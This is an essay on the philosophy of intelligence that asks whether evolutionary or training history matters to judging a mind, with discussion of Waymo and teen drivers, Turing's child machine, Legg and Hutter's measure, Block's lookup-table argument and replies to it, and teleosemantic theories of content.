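# Does the Origin of a Mind Matter to Judging Its Intelligence? Evolutionary and Training History versus Present Ability

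## Evolution, learning and training as origins of ability

People, other animals and machines acquire their abilities in different ways. Natural selection shaped the human brain over many millions of years, and each person then learns throughout life. Engineers design a machine and train it on data, often on far more text than one person could read. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether this history should count in judging how intelligent a system is now. Some hold that only present ability matters. Others think that history helps determine the content of a mental state, or that it is evidence about how a system produces its performance. Still others define intelligence as efficiency in learning, so they think judging it requires knowing what resources the system used to learn.

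Learning to drive is a standard example in the debate. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Rebecca Weast's *Teenagers*, a research summary for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, gives at least 70 supervised hours as current best practice, or 2,100 miles at 30 miles an hour. By the end of June 2026, the American company Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions more in simulation. Waymo retrains its models on what its fleet records, though not all of those miles served as training data.

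Needing less practice than a Waymo car does not show that the teenager is more intelligent, because the two reached different levels of skill. The teenager is still a beginner, and drivers aged 16 to 19 crash more than four times as often per mile as drivers of 20 and over, according to Weast. By the company's own count, Waymo cars are much safer than the average human driver, with 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets. These figures don't show how few miles a Waymo car would have needed to drive only as well as a new licence-holder.

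People and self-driving cars also begin learning to drive with different preparation. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the comparison unfair because people are "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an already trained model to a narrower task. By this argument, sixteen years of seeing, moving and dodging things prepare a person for the road. Waymo's cars also benefit from earlier training. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator built on a Google DeepMind model that had already trained on a very large and varied set of videos, which lets the company simulate events, such as a tornado, that its fleet has never recorded.

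The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, replying under the LessWrong post, agreed that the raw comparison does not compare like with like and proposed a fairer one. In his version, any known general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then get 30 hours in a real car. He argued that no existing algorithm would then drive competently, because otherwise somebody would already have built self-driving cars this way, since it would be so much easier. The post's author agreed that some algorithmic ideas are still missing but doubted that the method would be easy, partly because the resulting model might not fit in a car's computer. The author gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run either experiment,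 and Byrnes's inference from the absence of such a car is only as strong as his assumption that building one would be easy.

### Ability, performance and learning

Present ability, or capability, is what a system can do now under suitable conditions, including what it can now learn to do. A sixteen-year-old who has never driven cannot yet drive, but he can learn to within 70 hours, and that capacity to learn is part of his present ability. Performance is what a system does on a given occasion. It may understate or overstate the system's ability, as when a competent driver fails a road test because of nerves.

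Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A learner driver who reaches a certain standard in 40 hours is more sample-efficient than one who takes 80. A prior, or inductive bias, is whatever a learner brings to a task that makes some conclusions easier to reach than others. A learner driver who already expects a child to run after a rolling ball will brake the first time she sees a ball roll into the road. Waymo also uses the word "prior" for the detailed maps its cars carry before they set out.

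A system's present ability includes how quickly it can learn from now on, while the amount of data it has already used is part of its history. The teenager's 70 hours measure how fast a sixteen-year-old learns, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles are a running total. People who compare the two seldom ask how much more driving a Waymo car needs before it can handle a new city, which would be the figure comparable to the teenager's hours.

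### The stages by which people and machines acquire abilities

Natural selection is the slowest of the processes behind human ability. It acts on hereditary material over generations, and what a parent learns in life does not pass into the genes. Even so, no animal begins life with a randomly wired nervous system, as Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. The inherited plan then unfolds over years of development, and its timing matters for learning. Babies see poorly at first and their sight sharpens gradually, so in effect they learn from easier input before harder input.

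Learning begins during development, and the two are hard to separate. At six months, infants can distinguish individual monkeys' faces as well as people's. By nine months, they have specialised in human faces and lost the skill with monkeys. Culture also provides abilities that no individual has to work out alone. A learner driver, for example, receives the road signs, the traffic rules and the car itself from earlier generations.

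A machine's abilities start with its design. Most current systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called parameters, or weights. Engineers choose the network's layout, how to set its starting parameters (usually at random) and the rule by which training will change them. Even before training, these choices can build in a prior. The philosopher Daniel Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, gives the example of the convolutional network, a layout common in image recognition, which treats neighbouring parts of a picture as related and looks for the same pattern everywhere in the picture.

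In pretraining, a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, learns to predict text, and its parameters change a little with each batch. Later training focuses on improving particular skills. Human experts write example answers and marking schemes, and the model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task, as Patel describes, while training reinforces those that succeed.

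A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, but the model can still adapt. In in-context learning, a user puts a few examples or a page of instructions into the input, and the model applies them at once. It can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once. Researchers disagree about whether this is learning. Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models, once deployed, learn "essentially nothing". De Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning satisfies the mathematical definition of learning, even though the model stores no record of what it saw. Much of the disagreement is over whether learning has to last, because a model that picks up a new notation can use it for the rest of the session but loses it by the next one. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes an intermediate case, a language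 model whose weights keep changing while it reads.

### Turing's child machine

Researchers have compared these two histories since the field began. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how anyone could program a machine to converse like an adult, and noted that an adult mind has three sources: its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that the child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because a small mechanism would be easy to program.

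Turing did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process with evolution, matching the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the artificial process to be quicker because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness need not wait for a random mutation to fix it.

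Turing also assumed, "as a first approximation", that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. This has not held for language models. They start out close to his notebook with blank sheets, but filling it has taken far more text than any child encounters. Pretraining on that scale has no obvious place in Turing's scheme, and much of the later argument is about where it fits.

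### Inner and outer loops

Researchers in machine learning describe nested processes of this sort as loops. The inner loop is the fast learning that a learner does within one lifetime or one training run. The outer loop is the slow process, running over many lifetimes or runs, that shapes the learner itself. Grimmer states both in symbols. Let θ stand for the network's parameters and L(θ) for a score of how well it performs with them. Leaving out refinements, each step of the inner loop is

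θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + η∇L(θₙ)

where ∇L is the direction of change that raises the score fastest and η is the size of the step. The outer loop resets the learner after each run and adjusts its starting point θ₀, and the learning rule too, so as to raise a different quantity:

M = L(θ₁) + L(θ₂) + … + L(θ_N)

Because M adds up the scores along the whole run, a learner that improves early scores higher than one that reaches the same level late. Grimmer connects this sum with childhood by supposing that every failure at a task carries some risk of death. The chance of surviving to adulthood is then the product of the chances of surviving each step, and its logarithm is a sum of the same form as M. Selection for survival therefore favors fast learning. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, in which a species gets better over generations at learning the skills its young need.

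Researchers disagree about which stages of a machine's history belong in the inner loop and which in the outer loop. Dupoux and colleagues stay close to Turing. They place training in the inner loop, with a child's development, and say that research itself currently fills the role of evolution, through publications, shared code and engineers' trial and error. They would like to automate this outer loop, but acknowledge that doing so would require simulating millions of whole lives, each yielding a single data point. Grimmer also treats a training run as one lifetime, and notes that it already uses an evolutionary quantity of text.

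*From Memories to Maps* (2025), by contrast, puts training in the outer loop. Its inner loop is the trained network's learning within a task, which happens through changes in activity while the parameters stay fixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) first treats each phase of training as an inner loop and the human choices between phases as the outer loop. It then describes the pretrained model as the inner loop and the examples in a prompt as guiding the outer loop, which reverses the usage in *From Memories to Maps*.

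The disagreement over how to classify pretraining is partly about terms. "Inner" and "outer" are relative, and a language model involves at least three nested processes: research, training, and learning from a prompt, each of which shapes the next. Pretraining is inner relative to research and outer relative to learning from a prompt. The substantive disagreement is over whether pretraining corresponds to childhood or to evolution. If it corresponds to childhood, all of its text counts against the model in a comparison with a child. If it corresponds to evolution, as some writers hold, that text is excluded and only later training and prompts are counted.

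### Three claims about history

Arguments about the teenager and the car often conflate three largely unrelated claims. One is that history is part of what intelligence is. Patel uses such a definition, in which intelligence is sample efficiency, and applies it to past training. Under that definition, two equally skilled drivers can differ in intelligence because one of them needed a thousand times as much practice.

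A separate claim is that a mind's history is evidence of its intelligence. In the LessWrong discussion, Byrnes notes that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for board games, played 40 million games against itself, and he calls that number "a very important part of understanding the nature of AlphaZero". The number is evidence of how the program works, so someone who already knew exactly how it works might not need it.

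Ranking two learners requires giving them equal histories or correcting for the difference. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* relies on this rule when it treats sample efficiency as poorly defined until one specifies the priors. The same network can need far more data when it starts from random parameters than when it starts from a good base. Byrnes's corrected driving test also follows the rule, and he expects the machine to lose.

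A regulator who licenses cars on crash rates alone needs none of these claims, and a person can accept any one of them without the others. For example, a driving examiner might believe that competence consists entirely of what a driver can do today. She may still ask where a candidate practised, because her test covers one route and someone who rehearsed only that route may drive badly elsewhere. If she could test him on every road, she would not need to ask. She treats his history as evidence of competence but not as part of it, and she has no histories to equalise because she is certifying only one driver.

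Someone else may define intelligence as skill gained per unit of experience, and mean it literally. If the teenager learns fast because he inherited a good visual system, then on this definition the inheritance is part of what makes him intelligent, and correcting for it would be like docking a sprinter for long legs. So she rejects the rule about equal histories. She can also deny that a learner's history is good evidence of anything further, such as how it will cope with snow. (Trivially, whatever is part of intelligence is also a sign of it. The claim about evidence concerns inferences from history to something else.)

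An engineer who wants to know which of two learning algorithms is better has good reason to start both from the same state and train them on the same data. If one had received ten times as much data, its higher score would be little evidence that its algorithm was better. She can control for these differences and still believe that each finished system's intelligence depends only on its present abilities, even if she learns nothing from the systems' histories that she could not find out by testing them.

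## The view that only present ability counts, and Block's objection

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that two systems are equally intelligent if they can now do and learn the same things, however they acquired those abilities. AlphaZero makes this view attractive. It played 40 million games against itself in training, but its playing strength depends only on the moves it chooses now. Suppose someone had produced exactly the same network with only 40,000 games. Both copies would beat the same opponents and, if training resumed, would improve at the same rate. Anyone who calls one copy more intelligent has to accept that the difference will never show in what either does.

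People who hold this view can agree that training explains AlphaZero's strength, just as an apprenticeship explains a carpenter's skill. But a customer can judge that skill by looking at the carpenter's chairs.

### Turing's imitation game

In Turing's original imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He offered this as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he believed "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In what people now call the Turing test, the interrogator usually only has to tell a machine from a person.

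The typed messages separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator may ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move, but can't see, hear or touch the contestants. The arrangement also hides their histories, because the interrogator learns about a contestant's past only from what the contestant types, which may be false.

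A contestant's origin determines whether it may play the game, but not how well it does. Turing wanted to allow every engineering technique, including experimental methods that left the builders unable to explain how their machine worked, but he also wanted to exclude "men born in the usual manner". He could imagine a biologist growing a whole person from a single skin cell, and he did not want to call that building a thinking machine. He found no tidy way to exclude such cases while allowing every technique, so he admitted only digital computers.

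Turing also saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A man who pretended to be a machine would fail at once, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in a way so unlike ours that it could not pass for a person. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not worry anyone if a machine did play well. Passing is a reason to credit a machine with thought, even though failing does not show that it cannot think.

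### Defining intelligence by performance

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* quotes a passage in which the philosopher Michael Dummett applies similar reasoning to language. Dummett supposes that a Martian learns a human language, or that somebody devises a robot that behaves in every essential way like a speaker of it. He would credit either one with implicit knowledge of how the language works "with as much right as to a human speaker", even if their internal mechanisms were entirely different. Their histories also differ, since the Martian learned the language and the robot's makers devised its behavior, but Dummett gives that no weight.

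Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to make the idea exact. They wanted one measure for people, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies, so they could not tie it to particular senses, goals or hardware. An ordinary IQ score would not do, because it ranks a person against a group, and the group of existing machines keeps changing. Success at surviving or reproducing would not do either, since bacteria might then come out as the most intelligent life on Earth. A tester can't explain a task to a rat, or assume that a machine understands instructions, so Legg and Hutter score an agent by the rewards it collects, much as experimenters do with animals. Their measure is

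Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, defined only by how it acts after any given sequence of observations and rewards. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, with a cap on the total reward in each. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment that needs a 20-bit program therefore counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10 bits. The formula has no term for how the agent came by its behavior, so an agent that evolved and one that engineers wrote by hand get the same score if they act alike.

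Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects this use of the razor. An agent that does well in many simple environments may rank below a rival if complicated ones count for more. No general method exists for calculating K, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a test. The formula shows that one can define intelligence precisely without mentioning history, but people who agree about that may still rank the same systems differently.

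Several writers have used performance to argue that general AI already exists. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, cite the range of topics, tasks and languages that language models handle, and their ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples. They think a system that passes a test shouldn't also have to be built in a particular way. If the test isn't enough, they think people should improve it.

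In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego made a similar case in *Nature*. According to the university's statement, they assess machines as we assess people, using three levels of increasingly demanding evidence. The first level is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. The four judged that the leading language models had reached the first two levels. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

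The four scholars distinguish what intelligence requires from what people happen to have because of evolution. They don't think intelligence requires a body, for example, and mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Bergen grants that language models learned about the world in ways unlike human learning, and that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged, but he and his colleagues don't take this as a reason to withhold the word "intelligence".

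Johnson also mentions a Turing test at the same university in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. This far exceeds Turing's prediction that, by the end of the twentieth century, an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. But the model's higher score than real people is a slight problem for the test, because it suggests that the judges had a wrong idea of how people write.

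### The charge of a genetic fallacy

Someone who holds that only present ability counts can accuse opponents of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a thing by its origin when only its merits are relevant. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on who found it, so a mathematician who rejected a correct proof because a computer had reached it through a billion dead ends would be making this mistake. Someone who calls a program stupid because it needed 40 million games to learn is perhaps making it too.

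The charge works only if intelligence, like validity, does not depend on origin. Some properties do depend on origin. A forged banknote is counterfeit even if no bank can tell it from a real one. So the accuser needs a reason to think that intelligence is not like being counterfeit. One reason is that we mostly call people intelligent to explain or predict what they will do, and their present state is enough for that. This reason is good but not conclusive, because we also use the word to give credit, and credit often depends on how somebody achieved a thing.

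Using origin as evidence is not a fallacy either. A teacher who discovers that a pupil had the answer key is right to discount the pupil's mark. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reason this way themselves. They say that we assume a person who passes a law exam has a range of related skills, but that a model's pass shows less because engineers often tune models narrowly to the kind of question on the exam. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on LessWrong, argues that passing a Turing test would be much more impressive for a program built to track rats across a city than for one designed for the test. Someone who thinks that only ability counts can accept that history affects what a performance shows about ability.

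### Block's conversation machine

Block made the most influential objection to the view in 1981. He defended what he called psychologism, the doctrine that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the kind of internal information processing that produces it. He argued against behaviorists, who identify intelligence with behavior or a tendency to behave in certain ways. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being more intelligent than someone else.

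Block began by improving his opponents' position. He thought it silly to let human judges decide whether something is intelligent, because a very simple program can fool them. His example was ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with a stock question. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block also noted that someone who is paralysed or playing dumb can be intelligent without behaving intelligently. He therefore attacked a more careful view, which defines conversational intelligence by present ability rather than performance, as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything that anyone might say.

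He then described a machine with that capacity. English has a finite number of words, and a typist can type only so many in an hour, so the number of conversations that fit into an hour is finite, though enormous. A large and clever team of programmers selects the conversations in which at least one party's contributions are sensible throughout. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They record the selected conversations on tape.

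The machine only needs to search the tape. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds every recorded conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator replies with C. The machine then picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. Block also describes a version that avoids much of the repetition by storing the conversations as a branching tree, with one prepared reply to each thing the interrogator might type.

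If the programmers have done their job, the machine replies sensibly whatever the interrogator types, so it is intelligent by the careful definition. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". When it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun for that same conversation and put it on the tape. Block concludes that a capacity for sensible replies is not enough for intelligence, and that how the system produces them also matters.

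Block tells a story to show that we ordinarily use the word this way. A man named Jones plays brilliant chess against two of the world's best grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. He waits for the first grandmaster's move and plays it against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. The grandmasters are really playing each other, and Jones read about the trick in a comic book, so the games are no evidence that he is intelligent.

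Jones is less of a problem for the view than the machine is. He cannot play like a grandmaster, which would become clear if one of his opponents left. His performance overstates his ability, so someone who judges by ability will judge him correctly. Block's machine is harder to expose because it keeps its capacity when the programmers are gone. The people who wrote its tape never hear the questions it answers, and Block himself contrasts it with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only while somebody at the other end hears the questions.

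### Whether the objection concerns history

Block appeals to history when he credits the machine's replies to the people who wrote them. He also writes that "only a partly etiological notion of intelligent behavior will do the trick". "Etiological" means concerned with causes, and Block could mean the present causes of a reply, such as the machine's search of the tape, or the past ones, such as the programmers' writing of the tape. If he meant the past causes, his argument would count in favor of judging minds by their origin.

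Block makes clear in a footnote which he meant. He imagines that a cosmic accident, and not a team of programmers, produced the same machine. He says that it would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would still be "of the most elementary sort". Without programmers, the pun would show nobody's intelligence. The machine's history therefore determines whose intelligence the pun shows, but not whether the machine is intelligent.

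Block's definition of psychologism also implies that two systems that process information in the same way are equally intelligent whatever their pasts, because it makes intelligence depend on the character of the processing. So his argument, if it succeeds, refutes the claim that only behavior and the capacity for behavior count, but not the broader claim that only a system's present state, including its internal processing, counts. The two copies of AlphaZero have identical internal processing, so Block has no reason to rank one above the other.

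Block's treatment of designed machines fits this reading. He answers the worry that his verdict would extend to every machine, since engineers design them all. He says his argument does not rely on the principle that a designed machine shows only the intelligence of its engineers. He expected that if people ever made an intelligent machine, they would give it general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and its intelligence would then be its own. He adds that our intelligence is no less ours even if it came mainly from our parents' great skill and effort.

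AlphaZero passes this test easily, because its programmers did not foresee its moves and could not have found most of them. Language models are harder to judge. When a model repeats a passage from its training data word for word, the credit belongs to whoever wrote the passage, as with the pun. But a model can also write a program to a new specification, and no earlier author deserves the credit for that program. Critics who call these models "stochastic parrots" hold that they only recombine patterns from their training text. For Block, whether that is so would depend on how the model processes the text, and the fact that people wrote the text would not settle it.

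Block says little about what the right kind of processing would be. He writes that his machine lacks a certain "richness", that this may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and that he wishes he could say more. He does not want to require that the processing resemble ours. In his Martian example, people trade with Martians and enjoy their films, then discover that Martian minds work on different principles. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were never intelligent. He defends the gap in his account by arguing that one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive, even without a better definition.

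This is a fair refutation, but it leaves the hard cases open. Near the end of the paper, Block suggests that a robot that worked out a person's every response from a description of that person's psychology would arguably not be intelligent either, even though its processing would be complex. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber reports that Block later told him this suggestion went too far.

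### Ben-Yami's reply

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. He therefore thinks the example supports a version of behaviorism. He cites Wittgenstein's idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

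For this to work, the machine must behave differently from a person in some situation, and Block raises some possible differences in his own list of objections. A machine whose tape is a year old can't discuss this week's news. Block answers that the programmers could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has been out of touch for 25 years. A more serious difference is that the machine stops after an hour. Block answers that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a 500-year Turing test, and that programmers who know how long a test will last can always prepare a long enough tape.

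A behaviorist could reply that a person does not need to know in advance how long the conversation will be. Block anticipates a reply like this. He objects that to say people could go on indefinitely, one has to set aside death, boredom and the limits of memory, and talk about a language mechanism that would carry on if other mechanisms did not interfere, which a behaviorist isn't entitled to do. Still, this answer seems too quick for an ordinary case. A person who has talked for an hour can usually talk for another ten minutes, and one can find this out by continuing to talk to her. Whether Ben-Yami or Block is right depends on whether "the same capacity" means the same for an hour or the same for as long as anyone cares to test it. Block's machine matches a person only for a period that somebody fixed beforehand.

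### The size of the table

Block knew that his machine would be large. He took an estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10^1,500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that the machine only had to be logically possible, because his opponents were saying what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. He added that if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head.

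Shieber concedes the logical point but argues that it makes no practical difference. His argument has two parts, because a system could pass a test either by luck or by looking up its replies. He addresses luck with the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which someone tests a claim by asking random questions, and the chance of error shrinks very fast as the questions increase. Suppose a judge holds k conversations, chosen at random from all the possible ones, and gets sensible replies in at least three-quarters of them. A system able to handle less than half of all possible conversations would do this well with a probability below e^(−k/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

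Each further bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations that a lookup table has to cover, so a table of S bits can cover conversations of at most about log₂ S bits. For the storage capacity of the whole universe, Shieber uses a deliberately high figure of 10^200 bits, which gives a limit of about 670 bits. English carries around five bits per word, so the largest possible table would fail after some 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store 10^1,000 times as much, the limit would be only about 800 words. Infinitely divisible matter would not remove the limit. Shieber cites work in physics on which the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, however finely its contents can be divided.

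Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), takes into account the time signals need to cross the machine. A table the size of the universe would take too long to find its reply, so the longest test that any table could pass falls to about 27 seconds. The surface-area limit reduces this to 18 seconds. For a machine one mile in radius that stores a terabit in each cubic centimetre, the longest passable test is 5.6 seconds.

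The same arithmetic applies to real systems. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds about 1.6 × 10^13 bits, and a complete table of that size would cover conversations of roughly nine words. If a model of that size can talk sensibly for an hour on any subject, it cannot be looking up its replies in a complete table, as Block's machine does, though it may have memorized some passages.

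Shieber says this does not prove the Turing test sufficient for intelligence, because it rules out only one unintelligent way of passing and there may be others. Block suggested that a hybrid with a fairly small stock of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread things. Shieber and Block are also answering different questions. Block asks what intelligence is, so a machine too big for the universe can still be a counterexample to a definition. Shieber asks what we can infer when a system we could actually meet passes the test, and we can infer that it is not using a complete table. We can accept both answers and treat the capacity to converse as strong evidence of a certain kind of processing, but not as the same thing as intelligence.

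### Where the table could come from

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replied, more surprisingly, that the table might be intelligent. He too begins with its size. Even if each message has at most 500 characters and consists mostly of the 10,000 most common words, he counts more than 10^367 possible messages and more than 10^17,000 branching points in the full tree for an hour of about 50 exchanges. He uses these numbers mainly to ask how such a table could come to exist.

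Block's answer was that people would write the machine's replies, and McDermott thinks that would disqualify it. He starts with a clear case of cheating, in which an actor behind the screen plays Aunt Bertha. Next he imagines a crowd of actors who prepare a reply to every message the judge might send next. Then they work two messages ahead, then three, and finally they prepare the entire hour in advance. He argues that each step only lengthens the delay between writing a reply and sending it, so the judge never stops talking to the actors and starts talking to a machine.

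This argument is weaker than it looks, because a series of small steps can lead from a clear case to its opposite, as when a man loses his hair one strand at a time. The lack of a sharp boundary therefore does not show that the two ends are alike. Block's contrast with the radio still seems right, since the actors in the final case have finished their work before the judge starts typing. Disqualifying a contestant in a Turing test because of who made it is also odd, since the judge is supposed to go only by what it types. But McDermott needs this rule because he wants to know what the table would be if nobody had written it.

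His main argument describes another way to make one. Suppose a program accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's mind, whether or not it was conscious. It would read each message, update its beliefs, and reply. Compilers, which translate code into a form that a computer can run, often make programs faster by doing some of the work in advance. McDermott applies this technique on an absurdly large scale, replacing the instruction "read the next message" with a separate branch for every possible message. Within a branch the message is known, so the compiler can calculate the reply and the updated beliefs in advance and write them in. It then does the same for each later message until every branch reaches the end of the hour.

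The result is a huge list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this and then this, reply with that", which McDermott proves is equivalent to Block's table. The store of beliefs is gone, because the list already includes every effect it could have had on a reply. For example, if the judge says his name is Pradeep and later asks for it, that branch of the list already contains the reply "Pradeep", and branches where he gives a different name contain that name. Every step was mechanical and left the program's behavior unchanged. McDermott finds no plausible point at which the program stopped being intelligent, and concludes that if the original program had mental states, so does the table.

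Block could answer that the thinking took place during the compiling. To fill in the replies, the compiler has to run the model of Aunt Bertha through every conversation she could have, and the finished table only stores what she came up with. A student who works out every possible exam question at home and then reads the answers from a sheet did think, but not in the exam. McDermott's best response is that this comparison treats the small lookup program as the student, when the whole table is what should be compared with a person. Neither side has a decisive argument, and intuition is a poor guide to an object with more than 10^17,000 parts.

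Block and McDermott disagree about whether looking things up can ever amount to thinking, but both try to decide this from the machine as it is now, regardless of its origin. Block thinks the lookup table would be unintelligent even if it arose by accident. McDermott also considers a table that came together by chance, and he would ask whether it is equivalent to an optimized model of a mind, which depends only on its structure.

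### Learning as a present ability

Present ability includes the capacity to learn. This answers the common complaint that judging by present ability rewards stored knowledge and ignores learning. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, and then someone changes how the knights move. One program needs 1,000 games to play as well as before, and the other needs 100,000. They differed in ability before the rule changed, although no test of ordinary chess would have revealed the difference.

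Legg and Hutter's measure already takes learning into account. V adds up rewards starting with the agent's first action in an environment it may never have encountered, so an agent that quickly works out what brings reward will collect more than a slower one. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig likewise recommend tests that introduce new concepts or tasks, to see whether the test-taker can learn and use them on the spot. Block's table would do well on such a test for an hour, as the Pradeep example shows. After a restart, however, it would retain nothing the judge had taught it.

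It is less clear whose ability this is. A teenager's means of learning to drive are part of her. AlphaZero's finished network does not change when it plays, and it improves only if engineers run the training program again. Lasting changes to a language model's weights usually need a separate training procedure too. If the training procedure counts as part of the system, the system's present ability includes everything that further training would teach it, which is much more than the finished network could learn on its own. So people who agree that only present ability matters can still disagree about how intelligent a machine is, because they disagree about what counts as part of it.

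Even with a generous boundary, one disagreement remains with people who, like Patel, judge past training by its sample efficiency. If two learners have the same skills today and will learn equally fast from now on, Patel's definition still ranks the one that needed more data lower. On the view that only present ability counts, they are equally intelligent, and the extra data only shows how much it took to produce one of them.

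## The view that history gives mental states their content

Some philosophers think a mind's history matters because it helps determine what its mental states are about, which they call the states' content. This reason is separate from how much data or practice the mind needed. A belief that there is milk in the fridge, for example, is about milk, and it is true or false depending on what is in the fridge. Theories in the family called teleosemantics hold that content depends on functions, and most of their defenders think history fixes those functions. If they are right, two systems with exactly the same abilities may still differ in whether their internal states are about anything.

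### How a mental state can be wrong

On a simple theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the problem with someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Cats usually cause this mental state, but this time paper did. The simple theory therefore implies that the state means "cat or crumpled paper", and that he has made no mistake. Any other error would widen the content in the same way. Many philosophers think this refutes the theory, because they think a state that could never be wrong does not represent anything.

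The usual example in the debate is a frog, which darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond, the target is usually a fly, but an experimenter can get the frog to snap at a pellet. We would like to say that the frog has made a mistake, which requires a standard that its internal state has failed to meet.

Biologists already use such a standard when they say that an organ is malfunctioning. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because animals have hearts today as a result of the pumping that earlier hearts did. A selected-effects function is a past effect for which natural selection or a similar process favored a trait. A pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because the function depends on what earlier glands did. Likewise, if frogs have their detector because it led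 earlier frogs to flies, its signal can be about flies even when a pellet triggers it.

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is Z if Z results from the thing's being there and the thing is there because it does Z. But if a man grips a live electric pole and the current running through him stops him from letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current through. Wright's definition therefore makes letting the current through the function of the grip. Later theorists avoided this result by requiring a process of selection. Some also count only recent selection, so on their view a penguin's flippers, which evolved from wings, no longer have the function of flight.

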